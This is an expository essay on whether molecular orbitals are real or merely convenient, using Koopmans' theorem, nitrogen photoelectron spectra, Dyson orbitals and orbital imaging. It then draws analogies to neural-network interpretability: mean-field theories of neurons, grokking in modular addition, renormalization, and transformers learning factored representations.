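Every gain is larger than the standard for chemical accuracy, and natural orbitals also needed fewer determinants to reach a given energy. Thirion and colleagues suggest that carbon monoxide gains most because the mean-field description is least accurate for it. If the expansion included every determinant, both types of orbital would give the same energy, as long as they spanned the same space. The choice of orbitals matters because the expansion has to leave some determinants out. The best orbitals are not available at the start, because calculating exact natural orbitals requires the exact state.

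## Nitrogen: whether spectra and images show orbitals

A calculation can use many different sets of orbitals. But chemists also match individual orbitals to individual lines in a spectrum, and several groups have published what they describe as images of orbitals. If experiments single out particular orbitals, those orbitals are more than a choice of coordinates. The nitrogen molecule, N₂, is a useful test. The orbital picture works for its outermost electrons, apart from a mistake in their order, but fails for some of the deeper ones.

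### One line for each orbital

In photoelectron spectroscopy, light knocks electrons out of a molecule and a detector measures their kinetic energy. The rest of the photon's energy went into removing the electron. Photons from a helium lamp carry 21.22 electronvolts (eV), so if an electron leaves nitrogen with 5.62 eV, the ionization energy is 15.60 eV. The electrons come out at a few distinct energies, so the spectrum consists of lines, which the molecule's vibrations broaden into bands. Textbooks usually explain these lines with orbitals. Ellis, Feher and Wright, for example, define an ionization energy as the minimum energy needed to remove an electron from a particular orbital.

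Koopmans' theorem, from 1934, justifies this reading. Take the Hartree–Fock determinant and delete the electron in orbital i, leaving all the other orbitals exactly as they were. The molecule loses that electron's kinetic energy, its attraction to the nuclei and its average repulsion from each of the other electrons, including exchange. These add up to the orbital energy εᵢ, so

E(ion) − E(neutral) = −εᵢ

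A single orbital energy counts each of that electron's repulsions only once, so it needs no correction for double counting.

Koopmans' theorem leaves out two effects, as von Niessen (1991) explains in *Application of a Green's Function Method to the Calculation of Photoelectron Spectra*. After one electron leaves, the others rearrange, which lowers the energy of the ion, and both the molecule and the ion have correlation energy. The two errors tend to cancel. For helium, the theorem gives 0.918 hartrees, or 24.98 eV, and the measured value is 24.59 eV. If we let the ion relax but still ignore correlation, the result is 2.862 − 2.000 = 0.862 hartrees, or 23.45 eV, which is less accurate even though the calculation includes more of the physics. It is too low by 1.14 eV, which is the correlation energy of the neutral atom. The ion has no correlation energy because it has only one electron.

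### The wrong order in nitrogen

The nitrogen molecule has 14 electrons in seven orbitals. Chemists label an orbital σ if it is symmetric around the line through the two nuclei and π if it changes sign across a plane containing that line. The subscript g means that the orbital keeps its sign on reflection through the molecule's centre, and u means that it changes sign. The table compares the predictions of Koopmans' theorem, using nearly the best possible Hartree–Fock orbitals, with experiment for the outermost levels. The 1πᵤ level consists of two orbitals with the same energy.

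| Orbital | Koopmans' theorem (eV) | Measured (eV) |
|---|---|---|
| 1πᵤ | 16.7 | 16.98 |
| 3σ_g | 17.3 | 15.60 |
| 2σᵤ | 21.2 | 18.78 |

According to Hartree–Fock, the easiest electron to remove is in a 1πᵤ orbital, but in the experiment, removing an electron from 3σ_g takes 1.4 eV less energy than removing one from 1πᵤ.

Either omission could be the cause. Verhaegen, Richards and Moser (1967) ran separate Hartree–Fock calculations for the two lowest states of the ion, which lets the remaining electrons rearrange, and the order was still wrong. They then added estimates of the difference in correlation energy between the two states, which put them in the right order with a gap of 1.17 eV, compared with a measured 1.16 eV. (The gap in the table is wider because it applies to an ion that still has the neutral molecule's bond length.) Agreement to 0.01 eV is probably partly luck because the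 corrections were estimates, but the calculation suggests that correlation is responsible for the order.

Von Niessen separates Koopmans' approximation, which concerns the energies, from what he calls Koopmans' hypothesis, that each orbital produces one line. One line is expected because a photon acts on one electron at a time. The hypothesis can hold even when the approximate energies are inaccurate, and it does for nitrogen's outer electrons. Their three levels produce three main lines, and each line corresponds to an orbital.

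### One orbital, many lines

Even a spectrum that fits the orbital picture well has weak extra lines, called satellites. They appear when one electron leaves and another ends up in a higher orbital, so that the ion has two holes and one excited electron. A photon could not cause this if electrons were independent. The interaction between electrons transfers intensity from the main lines to the satellites.

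Nitrogen's 2σ_g orbital lies below 2σᵤ, with a Hartree–Fock energy of about −40 eV. Schirmer, Cederbaum and colleagues (1977), in *Strong Correlation Effects in inner Valence Ionization of N2 AND CO*, calculated the spectrum produced by removing an electron from it. They found several lines of roughly equal intensity, with no main line among them. In carbon monoxide, which has the same number of electrons, one line had about half of the corresponding orbital's intensity. Earlier X-ray experiments had found bands several electronvolts wide in this region, and the calculation accounted for their odd shape. According to von Niessen, later experiments at higher resolution found structure inside the bands that agrees qualitatively with the predictions.

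A small matrix shows how a line breaks up. Suppose the configuration with one hole and a configuration with two holes and an excited electron differ in energy by Δ, and that the Hamiltonian has an off-diagonal entry V between them. The true states of the ion are mixtures of the two. Only the one-hole part can receive intensity from the photon, so the two lines have shares of

½[1 ± Δ/√(Δ² + 4V²)]

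This is the formula for hydrogen's natural occupations, divided by two. It gives the main line 99% of the intensity if Δ is ten times V and 85% if Δ is twice V. If Δ is zero, each line gets half, however small V is, but the lines are then only 2V apart and may be too close to distinguish if V is small enough. The division of intensity therefore depends on the size of the interaction relative to the spacing of the levels. Large molecules have many closely spaced configurations with two holes and an excited electron, so von Niessen expects the breakdown to dominate this part of their spectra.

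In *Many-body effects in valence and core photoionization of molecules* (1980), Cederbaum, Domcke and colleagues compared orbitals across the whole range of energies. For an outer orbital, most of the intensity is in one line. They stress that inner valence orbitals, such as nitrogen's 2σ_g, often have no identifiable main line. Core orbitals, which lie close to a nucleus, usually do have one, except in molecules where the core hole draws a lot of charge from elsewhere. In *Breakdown of the molecular orbital picture of ionization for inner valence electrons* (1978), Domcke, Cederbaum and colleagues calculated that in hydrogen sulphide and phosphine, each outer orbital keeps more than 90% of its intensity in one line, while the inner valence orbital's intensity is spread over many.

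Counting bands is not a safe test either. Von Niessen describes two molecules, propynol and propiolic acid, whose spectra have the expected number of bands. In the calculations, though, two of the ion's states are nearly equal mixtures of a hole in one orbital and a hole in another. The Hamiltonian has no entry directly connecting these two configurations, so they mix only through configurations with two holes and an excited electron. One could match every band to an orbital, but two of the matches would be meaningless.

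### Dyson orbitals and pole strengths

One can define an orbital for each line without assuming independent electrons. Take the exact state of the molecule, with N electrons, and the exact state of the ion that the line leads to, with N − 1. The Dyson orbital is their overlap, integrated over all electrons but one:

d(r₁) = √N ∫ Ψ_N(r₁, r₂, …, r_N) Ψ*_{N−1}(r₂, …, r_N) dr₂ … dr_N

The result, d, is a function of one electron's position. The manual of Q-Chem, a quantum chemistry program, suggests interpreting it as the wavefunction of the departing electron. If the molecule's wavefunction is a single determinant and the ion's is the same determinant with one orbital empty, d is exactly that Hartree–Fock orbital.

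In general d is smaller than a normal orbital. The integral of |d|², called the pole strength, lies between 0 and 1. It is 1 when removing an electron only empties one orbital, and 0 when removing a single electron cannot connect the two states. The shares in the two-level example are pole strengths.

Relaxation alone is enough to lower the pole strength, as helium shows. If both helium electrons occupy the exponential orbital with ζ = 27/16, and the ion's electron occupies its exact orbital, with ζ = 2, then the Dyson orbital is the helium orbital multiplied by the overlap of the two exponentials, 0.989. The pole strength is the square of this overlap, 0.979. The remaining 2% goes to states in which the ion's electron is not in the lowest orbital.

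An orbital's contributions to the pole strengths of all the lines add up to its occupation number for one spin, which is close to 1 in a molecule like nitrogen. So when the 2σ_g line breaks up, the resulting lines together have almost all of its intensity.

Physicists call a hole a quasiparticle when one line keeps most of its strength. The hole and the disturbance it causes among the other electrons then behave together much like a single particle with a shifted energy. In nitrogen, the 3σ_g hole is a quasiparticle but the 2σ_g hole is not. A one-electron description can therefore be good for some electrons in a molecule and useless for others, and the pole strength measures how well it works for each.

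The shape of the orbital does not reveal this. In the two-level example, both lines have Dyson orbitals with exactly the same shape as the Hartree–Fock orbital, only scaled down. A perfect picture of either would look like a textbook orbital, even though the intensity is split in half.

### Pictures of orbitals

*Tomographic imaging of molecular orbitals*, published in *Nature* in 2004 by Jiro Itatani and colleagues, included an image of nitrogen's 3σ_g orbital. To make it, the group used an intense laser pulse that pulls an electron out of the molecule and, when the field reverses, drives it back. The electron and the ion recombine and emit light, whose spectrum depends on the overlap between the returning electron wave and the orbital the electron left. The group repeated the measurement with the molecules lined up at different angles to the laser and combined the results, much as a CT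 scanner combines X-ray measurements. The image had lobes of both signs, which a map of electron density could not show.

The reconstruction assumed that only one electron takes part and that the returning electron is a plane wave, undisturbed by the ion. Even without these assumptions, the process runs from the molecule to the ion and back, so it involves the Dyson orbital connecting the two. For 3σ_g, this orbital looks much like the Hartree–Fock orbital because the hole is a good quasiparticle.

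Five years earlier, *Nature* had printed "Orbitals observed" on its cover. Zuo, Kim and colleagues had used X-ray and electron diffraction to map the charge in a crystal of copper oxide, Cu₂O. They subtracted the charge the crystal would have if its ions were perfectly spherical. Around each copper atom, the remainder looked very like the textbook drawing of the d_z² orbital, a dumbbell with a ring around its middle.

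Scerri (2000), in *Have Orbitals Really Been Observed?*, objected that the experiment had measured electron density, as many others had before. For a single determinant, the density is the sum of |φ|² over all the occupied orbitals, so it does not show the orbitals' signs or how the density divides among them. The objection seems decisive against the claim on the magazine's cover but, as Scerri accepts, it does not cast doubt on the charge map.

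Scerri also argues more generally that orbitals in a many-electron atom cannot be observed even in principle, because quantum mechanics assigns definite states to the atom as a whole and orbitals are a coordinate system for writing those states down. The theory allows atoms to be observed, so he rejects the comparison between imaging orbitals and imaging atoms indirectly with a microscope. Whether his argument rules out the nitrogen image depends on which kind of orbital is meant, because a Dyson orbital is calculated from two states of whole systems.

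Scanning tunnelling microscopes have produced more supposed orbital pictures than any other instrument. A sharp tip passes over a molecule, and at certain voltages electrons tunnel into or out of the molecule, so a map of the current shows where this happens easily. Pham and Gordon disputed the usual interpretation of these maps as pictures of orbitals in a 2017 paper, *Can Orbitals Really Be Observed in Scanning Tunneling Microscopy Experiments?* Even specialists who make such images now describe them with some care. In *Distance and Voltage Dependence of Orbital Density Imaging Using a CO-Functionalized Tip*, Paschke, Lieske and colleagues (2025) say they measure resonances of a molecular ion, although researchers often call the results orbital density images.

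The images can also differ a great deal from the orbitals they are meant to show. *Scanning Tunnelling Microscopy for Molecules* (2024) examines platinum phthalocyanine, a flat, cross-shaped molecule. The image of its lowest empty orbital is bright along the diagonals, where the molecule has no atoms. Between the voltages for the highest occupied and the lowest empty orbital, the eight lobes of these orbitals fade, and four lobes appear along the arms of the cross, where both orbitals have little or no weight. Part of the distortion arises as the electrons travel through the vacuum to the tip, and orbitals at much lower energies also contribute strongly. So an image taken at one voltage may not show the orbital nearest in energy.

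### The same state from different orbitals

A further difficulty for the idea that experiments reveal a molecule's orbitals is that a determinant does not have a unique set. Take two electrons of the same spin in orbitals a and b, and define

a′ = (a + b)/√2 and b′ = (a − b)/√2

Multiplying out gives

a′(1)b′(2) − b′(1)a′(2) = −[a(1)b(2) − b(1)a(2)]

The overall sign has no physical meaning, so this is the same state. More generally, if we mix any number of occupied orbitals with a matrix U that keeps them orthogonal and normalized, the determinant is multiplied by det U, a number of magnitude 1. Every property of the state, including its energy and density, stays the same. Mixing in an empty orbital, however, changes the state.

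In nitrogen, the five outer occupied orbitals (2σ_g, 2σᵤ, 3σ_g and the two 1πᵤ) all spread over both atoms. Mixing them can give five others, a lone pair on each atom and three curved bonds between the atoms. These match the triple-bonded structure that students draw, and they give the same determinant as the original five.

Unlike localized orbitals, the spread-out orbitals each have a definite energy in the Hartree–Fock field, so Koopmans' theorem applies to them directly. For this reason, some chemists have regarded them as the real ones. Methane, CH₄, is the usual example. Its four bonds are equivalent, but its outer electrons give two bands, near 14 and 23 eV, which might suggest that localized bonds do not exist.

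But localized bonds explain the spectrum just as well. Suppose that removing an electron from any one bond costs an energy A, and that the Hamiltonian has an entry B between the state with the hole in one bond and the state with the hole in another. The four-by-four matrix with A on the diagonal and B everywhere else has one eigenvalue equal to A + 3B and three equal to A − B, so there are two levels. Setting A to 16.25 eV and B to 2.25 eV gives 23 and 14 eV. Two adjustable numbers will always fit two energies, but the number of levels follows from the symmetry alone. The spectrum shows that a hole does not stay in one bond, but leaves open whether the electrons of the neutral molecule were in localized bonds.

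Truhlar, Hiberty and colleagues (2019) argue in *Orbitals and the Interpretation of Photoelectron Spectroscopy and (e,2e) Ionization Experiments* that photoelectron spectra, tunnelling images and measurements of the momentum of ejected electrons show how the distribution of electrons changes on ionization, not how electrons behave beforehand. These experiments therefore cannot determine which orbitals are correct, and both localized and delocalized orbitals remain useful.

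A published reply, *Orbitals Permit the Interpretation of Core-Level Spectroscopies in Terms of Chemistry*, defends using orbitals to interpret X-ray spectra of core electrons, where they help explain individual features and identify the most important correlation effects. The two positions are closer than they seem, because Cederbaum and colleagues found that the one-electron picture usually holds for core electrons, among others, and a set of orbitals can explain a spectrum without being the only correct description of the molecule.

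Krylov (2020), in *From orbitals to observables and back*, answers the sceptics more substantially. She agrees that Hartree–Fock orbitals, and those of density functional theory, are not observable. But one can also derive one-electron functions from the exact states, and some of these, including Dyson orbitals, determine what an experiment measures. With enough data, one could in principle reconstruct them. The freedom to mix orbitals does not affect a Dyson orbital, because the two states it is derived from fix it up to an overall phase. This answers Scerri's general argument, at least for Dyson orbitals, but not Truhlar and colleagues' objection, since a Dyson orbital belongs to a pair of states and so describes a change.

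### Real, predictive or convenient

Whether orbitals are "valid" depends on what the word means. If it means real, in the sense that the molecule alone determines them, the orbitals of a single determinant are not valid, because infinitely many sets of orbitals describe the same state. Dyson orbitals come closer, although they depend on the ion as well as the molecule. They also don't always give a simple account, since nitrogen's 2σ_g electrons have several Dyson orbitals.

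If "valid" means predictive, the orbital picture is more valid for some orbitals than for others. Koopmans' theorem predicts the right number of outer lines for nitrogen but puts them in the wrong order, and it fails completely for 2σ_g. The pole strength shows where the orbital picture is reliable, but calculating it requires including the interactions that the picture leaves out.

Convenience is the easiest standard for orbitals to meet, and even orbitals that are not unique meet it well. King, Grzenda and colleagues (2025), in *Cartesian equivariant representations for learning and understanding molecular orbitals*, point out that chemists still use labels such as "bonding" and "antibonding" to choose the active space, a small group of orbitals within which to calculate strong correlation. They trained a neural network to predict how much each orbital's occupation varies across the configurations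 in the state, which would help automate this choice. Chemists can thus use the one-electron description to locate interactions that it cannot represent.

The same distinctions apply to features in a neural network. A feature may be a convenient label for a person reading the network's activations and still be one of many possible choices. Removing a feature resembles a photoelectron experiment because it shows how the network changes when the feature is gone. A counterpart to the pole strength would score each feature by the share of that change that one can predict from the feature alone.

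## Neurons trained one at a time against the rest of a network

The parts of a neural network that most resemble electrons in a mean field are single neurons. Take a network with one hidden layer of N neurons, whose output for an input x is the average of the neurons' contributions:

f(x) = (1/N) Σ gᵢ(x), where gᵢ(x) = aᵢφ(**w**ᵢ·x)

Here **w**ᵢ is the list of weights from the input to neuron i, φ is a fixed nonlinear function and aᵢ is the neuron's weight to the output. Because the output is a sum, the neurons are separable in their effects on it, but they are not separable in their effects on the training loss. If the loss is the average of (y − f)² over inputs, where y is the target, multiplying out the square gives

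⟨y²⟩ − (2/N) Σ ⟨y gᵢ⟩ + (1/N²) Σ ⟨gᵢ²⟩ + (2/N²) Σ ⟨gᵢgⱼ⟩

where angle brackets stand for averages and the last sum runs over all pairs of neurons. This has the same form as helium's Hamiltonian. Each neuron has a term that rewards it for matching the target, and each pair has a term that raises the loss if the two neurons do the same thing. A single pair's term is tiny, but each neuron belongs to N − 1 pairs, and their terms together can be as large as its own term for the target.

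If N is large, one neuron can barely change the total. To a good approximation it depends on the others only through the residual, y − f, which is the part of the target that the network has not yet fitted. Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan, in *Mean field sequence* (2026), build a theory of networks on this idea. Let b be the background that all the neurons create together, and p the distribution of the neurons' weights. The theory consists of two relations:

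p = F(b) and b = G(p)

F gives the distribution that results when neurons train against a fixed background, and G adds up the neurons to give the background. The background must therefore satisfy b = G(F(b)), which means it reproduces itself, as the charge cloud must in the Hartree–Fock loop. Vaintrob and Greenspan compare a neuron to a bakery that depends on the economy. The economy would hardly change if that one bakery closed, but it is only the sum of such businesses.

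An average should work better here than in helium, where each electron interacts with only one other electron, which can be far from its average position at any moment. The average of N independently drawn neurons typically differs from its expected value by about 1/√N of the spread of a single neuron, or about 2% of that spread for 2,048 neurons.

### The single-neuron experiment

Vaintrob and Greenspan tested the loop on a wide network with one hidden layer and two-dimensional inputs. Each hidden neuron has two input weights, which are the coordinates of a point in a plane. After ordinary training, in which all the neurons could influence each other, the points formed a cloud shaped like a clover leaf.

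Vaintrob and Greenspan then froze this network and trained 2,048 single neurons on its residual, each separately and from its own random start, so the new neurons could not interact during training. When plotted together, the neurons formed the same clover leaf. When combined into a new network, they gave a loss very similar to the original network's.

The Bayesian version of the theory explains why neurons trained on a network's error rebuild that network. A preference for small weights keeps the network from fitting the target completely, and the remaining error keeps its neurons away from their random starting distribution. The same error acts on a new neuron, which therefore ends up in the same distribution as the network's neurons. The new neuron's own contribution is too small to eliminate the error.

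The result depends on the right background. When Vaintrob and Greenspan used a background closer to a Gaussian process, the new neurons no longer matched it. A network becomes a Gaussian process in a different infinite-width limit, where neurons stop interacting. In that limit the hidden neurons keep essentially random weights, and only the output weights fit the data. How the weights scale as the network grows determines which limit it approaches. The Gaussian limit resembles ignoring the repulsion between helium's electrons, while the mean-field limit resembles averaging it.

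### How the background carries the interaction

The 2,048 neurons trained separately, but a network's neurons may still interact. The background came from neurons that had trained together, and the residual depends on what those neurons had already fitted. If a target has two equally large parts, A and B, and the existing neurons have fitted most of A, the residual is mostly B, so a new neuron trained alone will tend to fit B. If the existing neurons had fitted B instead, the same neuron would have fitted A.

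Vaintrob and Greenspan state the precise assumption, conditional independence, in a footnote. Once the background is fixed, one neuron's weights give, at least to a good approximation, no information about another's, though they can give a great deal when the background is not fixed.

The experiment also does not show how the frozen network would change in response to a large disturbance. Removing one neuron has little effect, but removing half would change the residual, and the remaining neurons would settle into a new distribution if training continued. Attribution graphs have a similar limitation because they hold a language model's attention patterns fixed while tracing other effects.

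### Modular addition

A theory of one neuron might seem too simple to describe an algorithm that needs many. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, provide a counterexample. They treat the weights of a trained network as random, with a probability that depends on how small the weights are and how well the network fits the data. After averaging over the output weights, the probability of one neuron's input weights **w** is proportional to e^(−S), where

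S(**w**) = |**w**|²/2σ_w² − (σ_a²/2N) [Σ t(x) φ(**w**·x)]²

The sum runs over the training examples. The constants σ_w² and σ_a² set the typical size of the weights before training, and t is the average residual divided by σ², where σ² is the amount of noise in training. A neuron's weights are therefore likely if they are small, or if the neuron's activity correlates with the remaining error.

To update t, one averages the product φ(**w**·x)φ(**w**·x′) over this distribution for every pair of inputs. The resulting table, called a kernel, determines the network's average output through a standard regression formula, and that output gives the new t. The quantity summed over neurons is thus the product of a neuron's activities on two inputs.

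The task is to add two numbers, n and m, modulo a prime P, as on a clock with P hours. Small networks trained on this task often memorize their examples first and much later suddenly start getting new ones right, which researchers call grokking. Neel Nanda and colleagues analyzed such a network and found that it represents the numbers as angles and adds them using trigonometric identities.

Rubin and colleagues study a simpler network whose hidden neurons square their input. The symmetries of addition allow them to treat each frequency k separately, and make the residual a fixed fraction of the target. The whole background then reduces to one number, the fraction a of the target that remains unlearned. Let Φ be the squared size of a neuron's weights at one frequency, taken to be equal for the two inputs. For that frequency, S is P times

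Φ − ua²Φ² + (γ/3)Φ³

The first term favours small weights. The second rewards correlation with the unlearned part, and its strength u grows as the noise falls. The third, with strength γ, is an extra penalty that stops the weights from growing without limit. The neurons in turn determine a through a = σ²/(λ + σ²), where λ is proportional to the average of Φ² over the neurons.

When ua² is small, the lowest value is at Φ = 0, and the weights stay small and random. As ua² grows, a second minimum appears at a larger Φ, and it becomes as low as the first when ua² = 2√(γ/3). Neurons can then switch to the second minimum, but each switch reduces a, which makes the remaining neurons less likely to switch. Only some neurons therefore switch, and the two kinds coexist, much as droplets form in a vapour until the pressure drops too low for more to form. Physicists call this a first-order phase transition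 with a mixed phase. For P = 401 and 1,000 neurons, the mixed phase begins when σ² falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over this range, a drops from 1 to 0.7.

The neurons that have switched contain the trigonometric method. At frequency k, such a neuron computes the square of cos α + cos β, where α is 2πkn/P plus a phase and β is 2πkm/P plus another phase. The square includes

2 cos α cos β = cos(α + β) + cos(α − β)

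and the first term on the right depends on n + m, as required. The other terms are unwanted. However, the phases are random and independent from neuron to neuron, so if each neuron's output weights match its own phases, the unwanted terms cancel in the sum. No single neuron adds the numbers cleanly, but a large population does, and it works because the neurons are independent given the background.

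Vaintrob and Greenspan call this a complete explanation, "experimentally verified to extremely high precision", and write that it predicts the fraction of the data at which generalization begins. The paper by Rubin and colleagues supports a narrower claim. Its modular calculation uses the entire addition table, so there are no unseen sums to generalize to, and the transition comes from reducing the noise. Rubin and colleagues solved the equation for *a* numerically, with a weight penalty chosen to keep the frequencies separate, and found that the form of the weights agreed with experiments by Andrey Gromov.

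The paper's own experiments trained networks on a different target, a linear function plus a cubic one, both depending on a single direction in the input. The distribution of weights over 200 networks came closer to the theory as the networks and datasets grew, and a transition appeared near σ² = 0.18. The networks learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, whereas the Gaussian limit would need about 500,000. In other runs, with only 600 examples, narrow networks showed the delayed drop in test error that is typical of grokking.

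### Where the average stops being enough

Mean-field theory works best when each part is affected by the sum of very many others. Vaintrob and Greenspan contrast this with the two-dimensional Ising model, a grid of spins that interact only with their neighbours, where local clusters matter but are lost in an average. Conditions are favourable in a fully connected layer because every neuron contributes to the same residual.

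One reader of their post asked whether the method needs a large excess of neurons, and what happens in networks that have little space and rely on superposition. Vaintrob replied that it needs far fewer neurons than the number of possible neuron functions would suggest, because the output on any one input is a simple average, which converges quickly. *Width-Robust Learnability in Mean-Field Bayesian Neural Networks* (Vaintrob and Hänni, 2026) has since proved that, for a fixed number of layers, an infinitely wide mean-field network can learn a function from a moderate number of examples exactly when a network of moderate width can, where "moderate" means bounded by a polynomial in the number of inputs. The proof selects a limited number of representative neurons from the infinite network and redraws the parts of them that the data barely affect. The resulting small network gives nearly the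 same output as the infinite one on every input.

So the mean-field limit, unlike the Gaussian limit, can express whatever algorithms small networks can learn in this sense. The Gaussian limit needs impractically many examples even for parity, the extension of XOR to many inputs. But Vaintrob and Hänni consider only inputs made of ±1s and an idealized Bayesian learner. They do not claim that ordinary training finds the same solutions or that the sizes involved are practical.

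Vaintrob's reply about superposition was more guarded. In a model he had studied, the superposed components behave like separate theories coupled by an interference term. But a narrow network is no longer in the usual mean-field setting, and the background must be heavily modified.

Narrow networks can also depend on individual neurons. *Mitigating the Curse of Detail* (Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel, 2025) distinguishes networks whose neurons all shift slightly towards a useful feature from networks in which particular neurons specialize in it. If a computation relies on one specialized neuron, removing that neuron changes the background substantially, so we can no longer safely treat the background as fixed. The paper's method also approximates the neurons as independent and links the layers only through average kernels. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel leave open how to handle interactions among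 several features, as in superposition.

Depth makes the loop harder to solve, because the background in each layer depends on the backgrounds in the other layers. Vaintrob and Greenspan say that the theory extends to any number of layers but works best for shallow networks, or for shallow mechanisms inside deep ones. PIRAMID, a research programme that continues this work, reported in July 2026 that it was developing a mean-field model in which neurons have non-trivial covariance with one another. This would go beyond the plain average, as correlation methods do in chemistry. The programme also plans to train networks on known logic circuits and test whether mean-field summaries can recover the gates and the connections between them. That test matters for interpretability because a correct distribution of neurons does not by itself give a list of features that a person can read.

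### Renormalization

The same group has proposed borrowing another method from physics, renormalization, which describes a system at a coarser scale. The method averages over the fine details, then adjusts the strengths of the remaining interactions to keep the large-scale predictions correct.

Three spins in a row show why the adjustment is necessary. Suppose the middle spin interacts with each of its neighbours with strength J (in units of the temperature), and the outer two do not interact directly. Averaging over the middle spin gives the outer two an interaction J′, where tanh J′ = (tanh J)². If J is 1, J′ is about 0.66. Similarly, if a feature dictionary omits a feature that influences two others, the description could gain an interaction between those two even if they do not interact directly.

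In *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) want interpretability tools to specify the scale at which they describe a network and to bound the influence of whatever they discard. They note that larger sparse autoencoders often split a coarse feature into finer ones, so that a "scientist" feature becomes separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Dictionary size therefore acts as a kind of resolution, though it may not match the scales at which the network organizes information. Physicists usually define scale by distance or energy. For networks, they list several candidates, such as context length and the noise level in image generators, and regard the choice as unsolved. They do not claim that networks are renormalizable in the strict sense.

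*Renormalization Redux* suggests applying the method to local interactions between sparse autoencoder features. In a comment on the essay, a reader asked whether this assumes that networks are fairly uniform inside, noting that the thermodynamics of a whole tiger reveals little about its tissues. The reply said it does not, and gave the example of impurities in metals, where physicists can treat the few nearest impurities individually and the distant ones as statistical noise on top of the regular metal. The equivalent for a given network behaviour would be to trace a few circuits in detail and represent the rest by a renormalized background. The reply described this as a hope, and added that the proposal involves no quantum effects, since "quantum field theory" in the essay's title refers to its statistical counterpart.

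## Transformers trained on data made of known parts

In the mean-field theory, neurons are independent of each other given the background. A similar condition on the training data determines whether a network can represent the parts of that data separately without losing anything. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) work out this condition and test it on transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They generate the data from parts they designed, so, as with helium, they can compare their results with an exact answer.

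### Predicting a hidden process

A language model reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to each possible next token. Instead of text, Shai and colleagues use sequences from simple machines, most of which are hidden Markov models. A hidden Markov model has a few internal states. At each step it emits a token and moves to a new state, with fixed probabilities, and an observer sees only the tokens.

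Suppose a machine has states A and B. From A it always emits 1, then stays in A or moves to B with equal probability. From B it either emits 1 and stays or emits 0 and moves to A, also with equal probability. After a 0, the machine is certainly in A. If a 1 follows, the probabilities of A and B are both ½. After a second 1 they are ⅓ and ⅔, and after a third, ¼ and ¾. The chance that the next token is 0 is always half the probability of B.

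Shai and colleagues call this list of probabilities the predictive vector, η. It contains everything that the past tokens reveal about future ones, so two histories with the same η lead to the same predictions. Let T(x) be the table of probabilities of emitting token x while moving from each state to each other state. Seeing x changes the vector to

η′ = ηT(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT(x))

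A predictive vector with d entries varies in only d − 1 dimensions, because its entries always add up to 1. Earlier experiments showed that a linear formula can recover this vector from the activations of a transformer trained on one such process.

### When separate beliefs are enough

When two machines run side by side and each token stands for a combination of their outputs, the joint predictive vector has an entry for every combination of hidden states. If an observer's beliefs about the two machines are independent, each entry is the product of one entry from each machine's vector. For example, (⅓, ⅔) for the first machine and (½, ½) for the second give (⅙, ⅙, ⅓, ⅓). Shai and colleagues call such a vector a "product state", a term from quantum mechanics, and write it η₁ ⊗ η₂. It is the uncorrelated case, as a single determinant is for electrons, though they do not make the comparison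 with orbitals.

A network could represent these beliefs jointly or in factored form. A joint representation can hold any distribution over the combinations, which takes 3⁵ − 1 = 242 dimensions for five factors with three-entry vectors. A factored representation gives each factor its own subspace, at right angles to the others, and takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions. The 242 dimensions correspond to the terms of the interaction expansion: 10 for single factors, 40 for pairs, 80 for triples, 80 for groups of four and 32 for all five together. The factored representation keeps only the 10 for single factors.

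These 10 dimensions are enough if the factors are conditionally independent, which means that for every token x,

T(x) = T₁(x) ⊗ T₂(x) ⊗ … ⊗ T_N(x)

Each factor then has its own update, because (η₁ ⊗ η₂)(T₁ ⊗ T₂) = η₁T₁ ⊗ η₂T₂, so a product state remains a product state after every token. Shai and colleagues prove that a linear map takes product states from the joint representation to the factored one without loss. The tensor product of the separate vectors recovers the joint one. A Hamiltonian without repulsion between electrons also preserves product states, because its time evolution is a product of one operator for each electron.

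Conditional independence still allows the factors to influence each other. For instance, the first machine's output might set the second machine's transition probabilities. If the token reveals that output, an observer knows which probabilities applied and can update the two vectors separately. The machines' states may then be correlated on average over all histories but independent given any particular history.

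The condition also makes the factors' effects separable on a logarithmic scale. The probability of the next token is a product of one number from each factor, so its logarithm is a sum with no interaction terms. The factors do interact on the probability scale.

### Two bits that always agree

Suppose the hidden state consists of two bits that always agree, with 00 and 11 equally likely. Each bit alone is 0 or 1 with probability ½. A factored representation stores only these separate probabilities, and multiplying them gives ¼ for each of the four combinations. The true distribution has one bit of entropy and the reconstructed one has two, so the factored representation has lost one bit of mutual information.

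If we list the combinations as 00, 01, 10 and 11, the true distribution minus the reconstructed one is ¼(1, −1, −1, 1). The interaction term in the four-neuron code had the same pattern. Shai and colleagues note that with two factors of two states each, the difference always lies along this direction. Bits that always disagree give a difference of the opposite sign, but their separate probabilities are the same, so a factored representation cannot distinguish them from bits that always agree. Similarly, two different states of hydrogen shared the same natural orbitals and occupations.

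The loss may show up only in later predictions. If the next token reveals only the first bit, the separate probabilities predict that token as well as possible. Afterwards, they still give the second bit a 50% chance of being 1, although its value is now certain.

Relative entropy is a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. By this measure, the closest product state to any joint distribution is the product of its separate distributions. With two factors, the distance between the joint distribution and that product is the mutual information. The mutual information therefore resembles the correlation energy, except that chemists choose the best orbitals, whereas here the parts are given. Choosing different parts could remove the loss. If the parts are "the first bit" and "whether the bits agree", the same distribution is a product state, because the second part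 has only one possible value.

### Five hidden factors

In the main experiments, Shai and colleagues combined five factors. Three were hidden Markov models, each with three states and three possible outputs. The other two each had four possible outputs and came from a process that no hidden Markov model with finitely many states can generate, though a vector with three entries describes it. Each combination of outputs had its own token, which makes 3³ × 4² = 432 tokens, or 433 with a start-of-sequence marker. Nothing about a token showed which outputs it stood for.

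The networks were small GPT-2-style transformers with four layers and sequences of eight tokens. The main ones had 120 activations per position, too few for 242 independent dimensions, so their results alone could not show whether a network with enough activations would still factor. Shai and colleagues therefore also trained networks with 480 activations per position, which gave similar results, as did sequences of 33 and 101 tokens.

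The dimension count was the smallest number of directions that accounted for 95% of the variance in the activations. By this measure, the factored representation should need 10 dimensions and the joint one 135. With five independent factors, the networks started at about 100, fell below 10 early in training and then settled at 11. A linear formula recovered the predictive vector of every factor.

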